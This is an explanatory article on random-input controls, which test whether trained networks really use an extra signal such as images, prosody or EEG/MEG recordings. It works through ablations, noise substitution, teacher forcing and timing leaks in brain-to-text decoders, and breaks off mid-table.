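# Random-input controls: how to test whether a trained network uses the signal fed to an added module

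## What it means for a network to use an input

A *random-input control* tests whether a neural network uses an extra signal, such as an image or a recording of brain activity, that it receives through an added module. The experimenter replaces the signal with something uninformative, often random noise, and compares the network's score with that of the normal system. If the score stays the same, the content of the signal probably did not produce it. What else the experimenter can conclude depends on when they replace the signal, what they replace it with and what they measure.

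Leo Breiman used a forerunner of this method in statistics in 2001. He measured the importance of an input variable by shuffling its values across the examples and recording how much accuracy the trained model lost. Hooker and Mentch wrote in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that such permutation tests are among the oldest and most popular ways of examining a complex model. Several known problems with these tests also arise when the input is a photograph.

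### A translator with a photograph

Suppose a program translates English into French and receives a photograph with each sentence. The photograph matters for "her glasses are on the table" because French has different words for spectacles (*lunettes*) and drinking glasses (*verres*), and the sentence doesn't show which the writer meant. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set of such cases, with a fitting picture for each possible translation of an ambiguous sentence. Many other sentences, such as "a brown dog runs across the grass", can be translated just as well without the picture.

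The *main network* is the part of the system that can do the task, well or badly, without the extra signal; here it is the text translator. The *auxiliary module* is the part that engineers add to process the extra signal and pass the result on, here an image-recognition network that converts a photograph into a list of numbers. That list enters the translator's computation at the *input slot*. The photograph itself is the *intended signal*, the data that the designers want the network to draw on through the slot. In symbols,

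$$y = f(x, g(s)),$$

where $x$ is the main input (the English sentence), $s$ the intended signal, $g$ the auxiliary module, $f$ the main network with its slot, and $y$ the output.

The formula allows $f$ to depend on its second argument but doesn't guarantee that it does. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) built a translator that shows this clearly. Its $f$ multiplies the numbers that represent the photograph by a gate and adds the product to the numbers that represent the sentence. The gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the sentence and the photograph. When the gate's values are all 0, the photograph has no effect and the system is a text-only translator. After training, the system scored slightly above a text-only translator on most test sets, but its gate values had shrunk almost to 0.

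### Why a higher score does not settle the matter

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and measures what changes. Neuroscientists have long studied brains this way, as *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) recounts. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Newell with introducing the term for technical systems. Machine learning researchers usually use ablations to justify a design choice. They build the system with and without a new module, and report that the version with the module scores higher. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complained that too many papers combined several changes without this check, which hid the source of their gains. It also warned that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

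A higher score after adding a module does not show that the network uses the module's input. The module brings both new information and new trainable weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and either could raise the score. In *Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?*, Moon and Brenner (2026) call this an attribution problem and examine it in a speech recogniser.

Moon and Brenner's main network contained HuBERT, a speech model already trained on audio, whose weights they left unchanged. The intended signal was prosody, features of the voice such as pitch and loudness. A small encoder supplied 64 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of speech, and twelve fusion modules used these numbers to adjust HuBERT's internal states. Moon and Brenner trained three versions of the recogniser. Baseline had no fusion modules, Learned had the modules and the prosody signal,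 and Null had the same modules but received zeros instead of the signal in both training and testing. Learned and Null each had 12.16 million trainable weights, and Baseline had 10.93 million.

On three collections of English speech, Null's word error rate (roughly, the number of transcription errors per hundred words) was 0.71 to 1.45 percentage points lower than Baseline's. Learned differed from Null by +0.07, −0.09 and +0.00 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Nearly all of Learned's improvement over Baseline therefore came with the extra trainable parts. An ordinary ablation, which compares only Learned with Baseline, would have shown an improvement of about 0.8 to 1.4 points, and readers could have concluded that prosody helps recognition.

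### Sensitivity, reliance and training benefit

The statement that a network "uses" a signal can mean three different things, and each needs its own comparison.

*Sensitivity* means that the output changes when the slot's content changes and everything else stays fixed. To test for it, the experimenter runs the trained network twice on the same $x$, once with $s$ and once with a *substitute* $\tilde{s}$, which may be noise, zeros, a constant or another example's signal. The experimenter then compares the two outputs with each other, not with the correct answers.

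*Reliance* means that the trained network's score falls when the slot's content becomes uninformative. The same two runs will do, but now the experimenter compares each output with the right answer, $y^*$. If $L$ is the loss, a number that grows with the error, then

$$\text{reliance} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y^*, f(x, g(\tilde{s})))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y^*, f(x, g(s)))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the ratio of the two losses, so that a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss and a value of 1 means no reliance. They note that a difference would serve as well, and a difference has the advantage of remaining defined when the normal loss is zero.

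Both of these tests use *test-time replacement*, in which the experimenter replaces the input only after training, when evaluating the network. In 2018, Elliott gave image-aided translation networks features from unrelated photographs and found no significant loss of quality, an early sign that such networks might not be using the images. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) took this result as its starting point.

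*Training benefit* means that a network trained with the intended signal performs better than one trained with a substitute. The experimenter tests for it by *training-time replacement*, which means training a second network with the substitute in the slot, either from the start or by further training an existing network, and comparing the two networks' scores. Moon and Brenner's comparison of Learned with Null is one example. Fisher and colleagues discuss a closely related method, in which the analyst fits a model with a variable and then again without it. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because it describes the fitting procedure. It does not measure how much either model relies on the variable, because the comparison is between two different models. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), which discusses telescopes that detect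 gamma rays, distinguishes the two approaches by their practical use. Analyzing a trained model identifies the features it relies on, whereas retraining without a feature measures how much performance would suffer if that feature were unavailable.

Reliance implies sensitivity, since a score cannot fall unless some outputs change, but a network can be sensitive to an input while its score barely changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, gave three ready-made models the transcript of a conversation along with the audio and video of one utterance, and asked them to name the speaker's emotion. They then replaced the audio and video with a *swapped signal*, which is a real signal from another example, in this case a different conversation. Its form is normal but its content is wrong. On the MELD data set, the swap changed 41.80% of Baichuan-Omni-1.5's predictions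 but lowered its accuracy only from 36.63% to 32.95%. Many changes don't affect accuracy, because the model switches from one wrong emotion to another, and changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

The measures diverged widely for another of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Genuine audio and video raised its accuracy on MELD by 1.00 point over the transcript alone, a gain that chance could explain. Yet swapped audio and video changed 18.78% of its predictions and lowered its accuracy to 3.72 points below its score with the transcript alone. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their figures are evidence about sensitivity and reliance but not about training benefit.

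### Two networks with zero error

A small example separates the three claims exactly. Let $x$ be a random number from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let the task be to output $y = x$. The signal $s$ is an exact copy of $x$, and the module passes it on unchanged. Consider two trained networks:

- Network A computes $x$.
- Network B computes $0.5x + 0.5s$.

Since $s = x$, both give the right answer every time, and no test on normal data can tell them apart.

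Suppose the experimenter replaces $s$ at test time with $n$, independent noise from the same standard normal distribution. A's output does not change. B outputs $0.5x + 0.5n$, which misses the target by $0.5(n - x)$. Its mean squared error is $0.25 \times (1 + 1) = 0.5$, because the variances of two independent quantities add. If the experimenter instead fixes $s$ at its mean, 0, then B outputs $0.5x$, misses by $0.5x$, and has a mean squared error of 0.25.

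Finally, the experimenter can retrain the network with noise in the slot. A network of the form $ax + bn$ has a mean squared error of $(a-1)^2 + b^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Training therefore produces network A from any starting network, and the error is 0 again.

| Content of the slot | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise, at test time only | 0 | 0.5 |
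| The mean of $s$, at test time only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Independent noise, after retraining on noise | 0 | 0 |

B is sensitive to the signal and relies on it, but the signal brings no training benefit, because a network that never receives it performs equally well. A is neither sensitive to the signal nor reliant on it.

Two published results confirm the figure of 0.5. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling an input raises the squared error by an average of twice its squared coefficient times its variance, which here is $2 \times 0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.5$. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a perfect predictor under squared loss, the rise in error equals the mean squared change in the output, so B's sensitivity and reliance are equal. This equality holds only for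 perfect predictors, and Baichuan was far from perfect on MELD.

Nothing in the data favours A over B. Every network of the form $wx + (1-w)s$ has zero error. If independent noise replaces $s$ at test time, the error becomes $2(1-w)^2$, which has no upper bound. Fisher and colleagues note more generally that equally accurate models may rely on quite different inputs. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) adds that copies of useful inputs are likely to enlarge the set of equally accurate models.

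The details of training determine which member of the set the network learns. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small corrective steps, produces exactly B if both weights start at zero. Because the two inputs are identical, the weights receive identical corrections and end at 0.5 each. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts the Lasso, a regression method that tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group, with the Elastic Net, which spreads the weight among them. A network's reliance on a redundant signal can therefore result from how it was trained, and does not show that the task requires the signal.

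The size of the damage to B also depends on the substitute chosen for its input. Noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ gives B an error of $0.25(1 + \sigma^2)$, so noise with a variance of 9 produces five times the error of standard noise, which has a variance of 1.

In training, $x$ and $s$ always agreed, but the noise test presents pairs that could never occur, such as $x = 2$, $s = -1$. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of unrestricted shuffling creating children who are retired. The linear example hides this problem because B's output for an impossible pair is still predictable. More flexible models have to extrapolate, and Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences in a simulation with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation tests on neural networks and random forests ranked those two above three others with the same true effect, while linear models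 gave the correct ranking.

One remedy is to draw the substitute from the values that $s$ could take given $x$. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes this scheme alongside plain shuffling. For B, it would give a reliance of exactly zero, because $s$ always equals $x$. Zero would be the correct measure of the information that $s$ adds to $x$, but it would not show that half of B's output comes through the slot.

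### A speech recogniser that resembles network B

The prosody experiment shows the same pattern at full scale. Learned did no better than Null, so the prosody signal brought no measurable training benefit. But when Moon and Brenner gave the finished Learned recogniser the prosody of a different utterance, its word error rate rose by 0.42 to 1.06 points, a significant increase on all three collections. Shuffling the right prosody in time raised it by less, 0.17 to 0.35 points. Like B, the recogniser had come to depend on a signal that an equally good recogniser could do without. One possible explanation, which Moon and Brenner suggest but did not test, is that HuBERT's states already carry much of the same information about the voice, as $x$ carries everything in $s$.

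Filling the slot with zeros raised Learned's word error rate by 4.85, 12.77 and 16.93 points on the three collections. The zeros did far more harm than a swapped signal, whereas in the two-network example the constant did less harm than the noise. B's constant was the mean of its signal and its arithmetic was linear, but Learned had never received an all-zero sequence in training. Null received the same zeros and transcribed as well as Learned did with genuine prosody. Moon and Brenner therefore treat the zero test as a sanity check and do not count the damage as evidence that prosody is useful.

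For an engineer deciding whether to build a prosody encoder, the relevant comparison is between Learned and Null, which shows almost no difference. For someone who already runs the Learned recogniser and whose encoder has started to fail, the test-time figures are more relevant, and they are a reason to repair it. The substitute can be used in training, in testing, in both or in neither, which gives four combinations to compare. Experiments on decoding text from brain recordings have used these combinations to separate the two questions.

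## Noise in training, in testing or in both: the brain-to-text controls

Brain-to-text systems turn recordings of brain activity into written words. The most accurate ones use electrodes surgically placed on or in the brain. To avoid surgery, many research groups use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. Both signals are weak and blurred, so researchers often connect an encoder for the recording to a pretrained language model. The language model is the main network, the encoder is the auxiliary module and the recording is the intended signal. The language model can write fluently whatever input it receives from the encoder, so fluent output is not evidence that the system used the recording.

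*Brain-to-text* (2015) reports an early check of this kind. Its system decoded spoken phrases from electrodes on the surface of the brain, with help from a dictionary and a language model. To measure what the dictionary and language model achieved alone, the developers retrained the system on recordings shifted by half their length, without moving the labels. This paired each label with the wrong stretch of real brain activity.

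*Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared text classifiers that received EEG features with classifiers that received random noise instead. The classifiers given noise did worse than text-only classifiers in all but one case, where the noise may have acted as regularization. On one task, detecting relations between entities in a sentence, the full EEG signal usually lowered performance more than noise did.

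### The four combinations

An experimenter can train a network on real signals or noise, and then test it on either. The four combinations, with the training condition named first, are signal/signal, signal/noise, noise/signal and noise/noise.

The gap between signal/signal and signal/noise measures reliance, and the gap between signal/signal and noise/noise measures training benefit. If $S$ is a score for which higher is better, and its two subscripts give the training and testing conditions ($s$ for signal, $n$ for noise), then

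$$\underbrace{S_{ss}-S_{sn}}_{\text{reliance}}=\underbrace{(S_{ss}-S_{nn})}_{\text{training benefit}}+\underbrace{(S_{nn}-S_{sn})}_{\text{cost of mismatch}}.$$

The last term compares two networks that both receive noise in testing. It is positive when the network trained on the real signal performs worse with noise than the one trained on noise. In the earlier example of network B, which averaged two copies of the same number, the whole reliance of 0.5 came from mismatch and the training benefit was zero. Mismatch also caused nearly all the damage that zeros did to Moon and Brenner's speech recogniser. An experimenter who runs only signal/signal and signal/noise cannot tell how much of the reliance comes from mismatch and how much from the training benefit.

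Noise/signal shows how much the score can change without decoding. A network trained only on noise cannot have learned to decode brain recordings. If its score changes when recordings replace the noise at test time, the cause must be something else, such as a difference in scale between the two kinds of input, or chance. A gap between signal/signal and signal/noise is little evidence of decoding if it is no larger than that change.

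### BART, Pegasus and T5 on recordings of readers

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues ran all four combinations on a decoder that Wang and Ji published in 2022. According to Jo and colleagues, earlier work on such decoders reported high scores with EEG but never compared them with scores on noise.

The recordings came from ZuCo, a public collection in which volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. The eye-tracking data show when the reader looked at each word, so researchers can split the EEG recording into one piece per word. Each piece became a list of 840 numbers, which give the average strength of the signal at each electrode in eight frequency bands. A six-layer transformer encoder processed these lists in sequence and passed its output to BART, a language model already trained on large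 amounts of text. Jo and colleagues also tried two other pretrained models, Pegasus and T5, in place of BART. They divided the data by sentence, so that no test sentence occurred in training, and kept the version of each network that had the lowest loss on a separate development set.

The substitute consisted of random numbers from a normal distribution. The main score was BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty for output that is too short. These are BART's scores:

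| Training | Testing | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| noise | noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Real EEG in both training and testing gave the lowest score in each column, and noise in both gave the highest. The differences are tiny, but they are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the decoder were reading brain activity. Reliance was −0.03 points with teacher forcing and −0.18 without it, and training benefit was −0.38 and −0.53, respectively.

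### How teacher forcing hides an unread slot

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In training, developers usually give the model the correct preceding tokens instead of its own guesses, since one early mistake could otherwise spoil the rest of the sentence. This is *teacher forcing*. It is a sound way to train, but a system in real use has no correct text to draw on. Wang and Ji's evaluation kept teacher forcing switched on in testing. Writing $y^*_{<t}$ for the correct tokens before position $t$ and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ for the model's own earlier output, the two kinds of test score different predictions:

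$$p(y_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, g(s)) \quad\text{with teacher forcing,}\qquad p(y_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t},\, g(s)) \quad\text{without.}$$

Teacher forcing gives the main network the true sentence up to the word it has to predict, and a good language model can often predict the next word from that alone. Without teacher forcing, the network works from its own earlier output, which contains information about the true sentence only if that information came through the slot.

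In one example from Jo and colleagues, the review sentence is "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the network trained and tested on EEG produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The network trained and tested on noise produced the same string. Another review contains the word "Tinseltown". Both networks failed to guess how the word began but then completed it correctly with "seltown", because teacher forcing had by then given them its beginning.

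Without teacher forcing, the EEG network produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for the first review. The noise network's output described a man with a degree from the University of Virginia. Many outputs began with "He was" regardless of what the person had been reading, presumably because the training text includes Wikipedia biographies.

In the EEG/EEG condition of this experiment, teacher forcing multiplied BLEU-1 by 2.6 for T5, 2.9 for BART and 4.5 for Pegasus. Even with teacher forcing on, the noise scores are enough to keep a reader from mistaking the EEG/EEG score of 39.31 for a rough but real translation of brain activity. Switching teacher forcing off is still worthwhile, because correct preceding words can make a weak signal redundant, just as the photograph of a brown dog was redundant for a translator who had the sentence. With teacher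 forcing on, a decoder that uses the recording a little might appear not to use it at all.

### A match to two decimals, and a small gap

Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing a task in which volunteers read for specific information with a second set of ordinary Wikipedia reading. When tested on EEG with teacher forcing, the BART network trained on EEG scored 41.22, 24.18, 13.87 and 7.77 on BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, which count matching sequences of up to four words. It got the same four scores when tested on noise. At least some of its outputs differed, because its word error rate changed slightly, from 75.33% to 75.31%.

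T5 without teacher forcing is the only case that leaves some room for doubt. After training on EEG, it scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise in the first set of tasks, and 16.76 and 15.70 in the second. The noise/signal condition gives a baseline for these gaps, because a T5 trained on noise cannot decode anything. That network scored 0.41 points higher on EEG than on noise in the first set and 0.40 points lower in the second. The EEG-trained network's gaps of 1.22 and 1.06 points are more than twice as large, and both favour EEG. However, the two sets share two of their three reading tasks, so the second result is only partly independent of the first, and Jo and colleagues give no error bars.

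Even a real gap of one point doesn't necessarily mean that T5 decoded words from brain activity. The film reviews and Wikipedia sentences came from separate reading tasks, and the recordings may differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to language, such as electrode placement or the reader's tiredness. A network that could distinguish the tasks could match its output to the topic, such as films or politicians, which is enough to raise BLEU-1 slightly. Swapping recordings between sentences of the same reading task would test this. If the gap remained after such swaps, the recordings would have supplied only the genre.

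### An ignored encoder or a constant one

In the formula $y = f(x, g(s))$, the score can stay the same under noise for two reasons. The language model $f$ may ignore the encoder's output, or the encoder $g$ may produce nearly the same output for every input, in which case the score could stay the same even if $f$ uses that output. The four scores cannot separate these explanations, because the noise enters before the encoder and the experimenter looks only at the generated text.

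Two further measurements would. One takes the encoder's outputs for many recordings and computes how much they vary relative to their size:

$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(s) - \bar{g}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(s)\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average output. $V$ is 0 if the encoder always produces the same vectors. A small $V$ doesn't settle the matter alone, since later layers can amplify small differences, so the experimenter also bypasses the encoder and puts quite different vectors directly into the language model's slot. If $V$ is near 0 and the inserted vectors change the text, the encoder has collapsed to a constant. If $V$ is large and the text stays as it was, the language model is ignoring the encoder. The remedies differ too, because a better encoder would be wasted on a language model that doesn't read it.

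Jo and colleagues report neither measurement, but their sample outputs count against the extreme version of both explanations. Without teacher forcing, the EEG network produced text about an election to Congress for one film review and about a member of the Democratic National Committee for another. Both runs started with no text, and the search procedure that picked the words normally makes no random choices, so information passing through the slot must have changed the output. That information may have been only the number of words in the sentence, since the encoder receives one list of numbers per word. In the previous section's terms, this decoder was sensitive to its slot but did not rely on it.

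### Duration as a clue

A *leak* is information about the right answer that remains when noise replaces the real signal, such as the length of a sentence. If there is a leak, a high score on noise may mean that the noise was informative. Comparing noise with the real signal then measures only what the signal adds to the leak.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, measured how much information can leak through a recording's duration. They used MEG recordings of 27 people listening to English stories. An encoder converted each recording into a form that Whisper, a speech recognition model, could use, and Whisper was tested on whether it ranked the correct next token first. Each recording was as long as its sentence. Networks process examples in batches of equal length, so the researchers padded the shorter recordings and added a mask that marks which time steps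 are real. Both the padding and the mask reveal how long the sentence lasted.

With real MEG, the system put the right token first in 90.6% of cases. With Gaussian noise of the same duration it did so in 66.3%, and random guessing would have achieved 0.8%. When the researchers cut all the recordings into three-second windows, accuracy fell to 5.10% with MEG and 1.53% with noise. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise result as near the random baseline, which was 0.05% for these windows, but it is about thirty times that baseline. A system that has merely learned which tokens are common might account for the difference.

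Duration is a strong clue because the volunteers in these data sets hear the same stories. A random division of the data can put one listener's recording of a sentence into training and another's into testing. The duration then nearly identifies a sentence whose text the network has already seen. At 120 samples per second, even a tenth of a second's difference between two sentences amounts to 12 samples. Zhang and colleagues recommend two controls: fixed windows, which remove the differences in length, and a *stimulus-identity split*, which assigns all recordings of the same stretch of speech to the same part of the data, so that the network isn't tested on sentences it saw in training.

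Their appendix describes the padding, the masks and the encoder, but not whether the network that produced the 66.3% was trained on noise or only tested on it. If it was trained on noise, the result shows that duration is enough to learn the task from. If it was trained on MEG, the result applies only to that network, which must have learned to rely on duration even with brain activity available. In both cases, duration leaks information that the network can use. But the difference between 90.6% and 66.3% does not estimate how much the brain activity contributed, as the 5.10% under fixed windows shows.

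The same paper contains a second experiment in which the training history is clear. The network received three seconds of MEG and had to pick the matching three seconds of audio out of 1,464 candidates. With fixed windows and a stimulus-identity split, it chose correctly in about 44% of cases. The researchers then gave the trained network noise without retraining it, and its accuracy fell to 0.079%, against 0.068% for guessing. Noise with the mean and standard deviation of each real window gave 0.054%. This drop is good evidence that the network relies on the recording. The task also offers no sentence context from which a language model could guess, so a score far above chance has to come from what is fed into the slot. Retrieval is a different task from predicting tokens, so the 44% should be compared with these chance figures and not with the 66.3%.

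Sentence length can still affect retrieval accuracy after the windows are made equal in length. Zhang and colleagues added up the evidence from all the windows of a sentence, which raised retrieval accuracy to 52.1%. Without a correction for the number of candidate windows in each sentence, accuracy rose to 71.2%. They attributed the excess to long sentences, which collected more support because they had more candidate windows.

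### Timing in overlapping windows

*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a less obvious leak in an influential MEG decoder that d'Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025. That decoder takes a three-second window from the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together. Every window has the same length, so the windows don't seem to reveal duration.

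But people speak several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. If one word starts at time $t_i$ and the next at $t_{i+1}$, the shared stretch of recording is displaced by $d = t_{i+1} - t_i$ between the two windows. A network can recover $d$ by sliding one window along the other until the shared samples line up. In the data that Jayalath and Parker Jones studied, neighbouring windows shared 90.6% of their samples on average, which corresponds to a displacement of about 0.28 seconds. The displacement had a correlation of 0.90 with the duration of the spoken word, and duration helps identify the word because a very short one is much more likely to be "the".

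To test the leak, the researchers trained and tested the decoder on an artificial signal generated without reference to the words, and cut it into windows at the words' true starting times. The signal consisted of smoothed random pulses, which are easy to recognise after a shift. Plain Gaussian noise would have contained the same overlaps, but they judged that it would give the encoder's early layers too little structure to learn from. A researcher who tried only plain noise and found a low score might have missed the leak.

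The task was to identify the fifty most frequent words, with every word counting equally, so that guessing would score 2%.

| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each word by itself | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8% |

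Processing the words together had seemed to raise accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3%, but the artificial signal reproduced almost all of that gain. The result also held for 32 other listeners and in two other data sets. Older results from d'Ascoli and colleagues fit the same explanation, since joint processing had helped in all nine of the data sets they analysed except the two whose reading tasks showed every word for the same time.

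The last row of the table is above 2% even though the overlaps are gone. The decoder in that condition still processed a sentence's windows as a sequence, so word position and sentence length may have helped it. The 9.5% came from a decoder that saw one window at a time, so 5.8% is not a fair baseline for it.

The MEG recordings contained useful information, even though training on them barely helped the decoder that processed words together. When Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the shortcut by decoding each word alone, the network learned to extract word-specific information from the MEG, and the sentences they assembled from its predictions became much more accurate.

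### Leaks that the noise itself can carry

Length and timing can leak information even though they are separate from the signal's values. An experimenter can also introduce a leak through the random numbers themselves, and two common choices do this.

A control can give the noise the mean and variance of the particular recording it replaces. This is reasonable, since noise on the wrong scale may disrupt the network for irrelevant reasons. But a recording's variance can depend on the reader, the session or the task, and any of these can be related to the text. The network can estimate that variance precisely from the noise. The standard error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ independent normal values is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$. For a sentence of 20 words with 840 numbers each, $n$ is 16,800 and the error is about half a percent of $\sigma$. If recordings for film reviews had a standard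 deviation even a few percent larger than those for Wikipedia sentences, the matched noise would indicate which kind of text to write.

Computing the statistics over the whole training set avoids this. Jayalath and Parker Jones estimated a mean and a variance for every sensor and time point from 10,000 training windows and used those values to generate the noise for every test word, so their noise resembles MEG in general rather than any particular recording. Zhang and colleagues matched noise to individual windows in the retrieval test, and the network scored at chance on it. That network had trained on real MEG, so the result shows only that it did not exploit the windows' means and variances. A network trained on matched noise might learn to use them.

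The experimenter must also choose how often to draw new noise in training. Suppose each training example receives one random vector at the start and keeps it through all 30 passes over the data. The vector contains no information about the sentence, but it identifies the example. Two independent vectors of 840 normally distributed values have a correlation of about 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{840} \approx 0.035$. Jo and colleagues' first set of tasks has 10,710 training examples. With that many vectors, a given vector's highest correlation with any other would rarely exceed 0.15, whereas its correlation with itself is 1. A large network can therefore memorize which vector goes with which sentence. Its training loss falls, and someone watching only that loss could think the network had learned the task from noise.

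The noise vectors used in testing match none of those used in training. The network has learned to rely on an input that is now misleading, so its noise/noise score may be worse than that of a network without the input. The comparison with signal/signal would then exaggerate the training benefit of the real signal. The opposite error occurs if the experimenter ties the noise to the sentence, for instance by seeding the random number generator with the sentence's number, and the same sentence appears in both training and testing. The network can then use the vector to identify the sentence, which inflates the noise/noise score. This could happen in ZuCo, where about a dozen people read each sentence, if some readings of a sentence were used for training and others for testing.

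Drawing fresh noise at every pass prevents this memorizing. Jayalath and Parker Jones generated a new artificial signal each time a training sentence came up. They used fixed seeds for the validation and test sentences, which made the results repeatable. The network could not have learned to match those fixed signals to their sentences, because none of the sentences occurred in training.

### Decoders that pass

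In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) evaluate research on "credibility" as well as output quality, robustness and efficiency. Credibility covers controls such as these, along with statistical support and reproducibility. If a study lacks a control, they treat whether the decoder works as unknown.

A baseline without any brain signal can also show how lenient a score is. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing the numbers that a language model assigns to their words. Zhang and colleagues scored the fixed answer "the the" against every sentence and got a BERTScore of 0.868, although the word error rate was 95%. An earlier study had reported a lower BERTScore, about 0.84, for text decoded from MEG.

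The repaired decoder that Jayalath and Parker Jones call SimpleB2T has the most informative set of baselines. Its encoder scores 92 candidate words for each position in a sentence, and the language model Qwen3-8B scores how plausible the whole sentence is. The program then searches for the sentence with the best weighted sum. For testing, the researchers composed 100 short requests that a hospital patient might make and assembled the brain data for each from separate recordings of its words, so that no two neighbouring windows overlapped. With five recordings per word, the word error rates were as follows:

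| Evidence | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Encoder with MEG, no language model | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Language model and encoder with noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and encoder outputs shuffled between words | 88.3% |
| Language model and encoder with MEG | 36.6% |

The system did far worse with noise than the language model did alone. The encoder cannot flag meaningless input, so it still scores some words above others, and the weighting, which the researchers had tuned on real recordings, applies those scores at full strength. The 60.5-point gap between noise and MEG therefore overstates how much the system uses the recording. The improvement over the language model alone is 37.2 points, which is still large. The shuffled outputs came from real recordings and had a normal form, so the unfamiliarity of noise cannot explain why MEG did better than the shuffled outputs.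 The decoder receives the start time of each word and the number of words, but all the baselines also use the number of words.

Jayalath and Parker Jones also applied their artificial signal to Brain2Qwerty, a system that decodes typed text from MEG windows aligned with the keystrokes, because the rhythm of typing might reveal the letters. On test data, the artificial signal reached 6.8% accuracy per character, compared with 3.45% for guessing and 34.9% for real MEG. Timing therefore provides a little information about the letters but explains only a small part of the system's performance.

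The evidence for EEG is weaker. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, trained and tested eight models on noise instead of ZuCo's EEG and could not statistically distinguish the results from those with real EEG. They attribute the failure to the data, since EEG drifts from day to day and no ZuCo reader repeats a sentence across sessions. They therefore recorded two people who imagined the same Chinese sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. In their main test, the network had to produce a vector, rather than text, close to the one that a language model assigns to the correct sentence. On this measure, a correlation expressed as a percentage, the eight models scored 9.13 to 17.13 with EEG and 1.44 to 6.51 with noise.

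For all eight models, those noise scores equal the noise scores on ZuCo to two decimals, although the sentences, language and participants are different. The most likely explanation is that Zhang, Bao and colleagues reused the ZuCo numbers for the new data. If so, the new data have no noise control of their own. They need one because the design repeats sentences across sessions and the sentences vary from 6 to 15 characters, so the length of a recording could help to identify its text. Feeding noise of matching length to a network trained on the new data would show how much of the gap between EEG and noise comes from recording length. On BLEU-1, where the network has to produce text, the advantage of EEG largely disappears. The version of the BART decoder that the team tested scored 14.36 with EEG from the new data and 14.18 with noise.

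Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), by contrast, report success on ZuCo itself in *Brain-CLIPLM*. Their encoder extracts a few keywords from the EEG, and a language model expands them into a sentence using the five most similar sentences from the corpus. In 67.6% of cases, the true sentence was among the five closest matches to the result in a pool of 300 to 407, where chance would give less than 2%. As controls, they gave the language model random keywords, to measure what it can do without the EEG, and keywords from the true sentence, to set an upper limit. They conclude that the decoded keywords carry information about the particular sentence that the language model could not have supplied.

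The random keywords replace the encoder's output, whereas Jo and colleagues replaced its input. An encoder that had learned only which keywords are frequent, or which tend to appear in sentences of a certain length, could still beat random keywords. Replacing the brain activity with noise of the same length, in both training and testing, would remove the signal but still let the encoder use those patterns. Knowing how many clues noise provides is especially important here because the corpus that supplies the similar sentences also includes the test sentences, so a modest clue can be enough to retrieve the exact answer.

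## What to feed in place of the signal

Random noise is only one possible substitute for the signal, and the choice of substitute can reverse the conclusion. In *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 43% to 1% when it received random vectors, but only to 42% when it received the signal from a different problem.

### Form and content

The *content* of a signal is whatever distinguishes it from other examples' signals and could help with the answer. Its *form* is what all the signals have in common, such as their scale, their typical values and how those values vary together. Training adapts a network to both, so an ideal substitute would remove the content and keep the form. None of the usual substitutes fully achieves this, and each fails in a different way.

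| Substitute | What it keeps of the form | What it destroys of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the slot | Nothing, and later inputs may change position | All of it |
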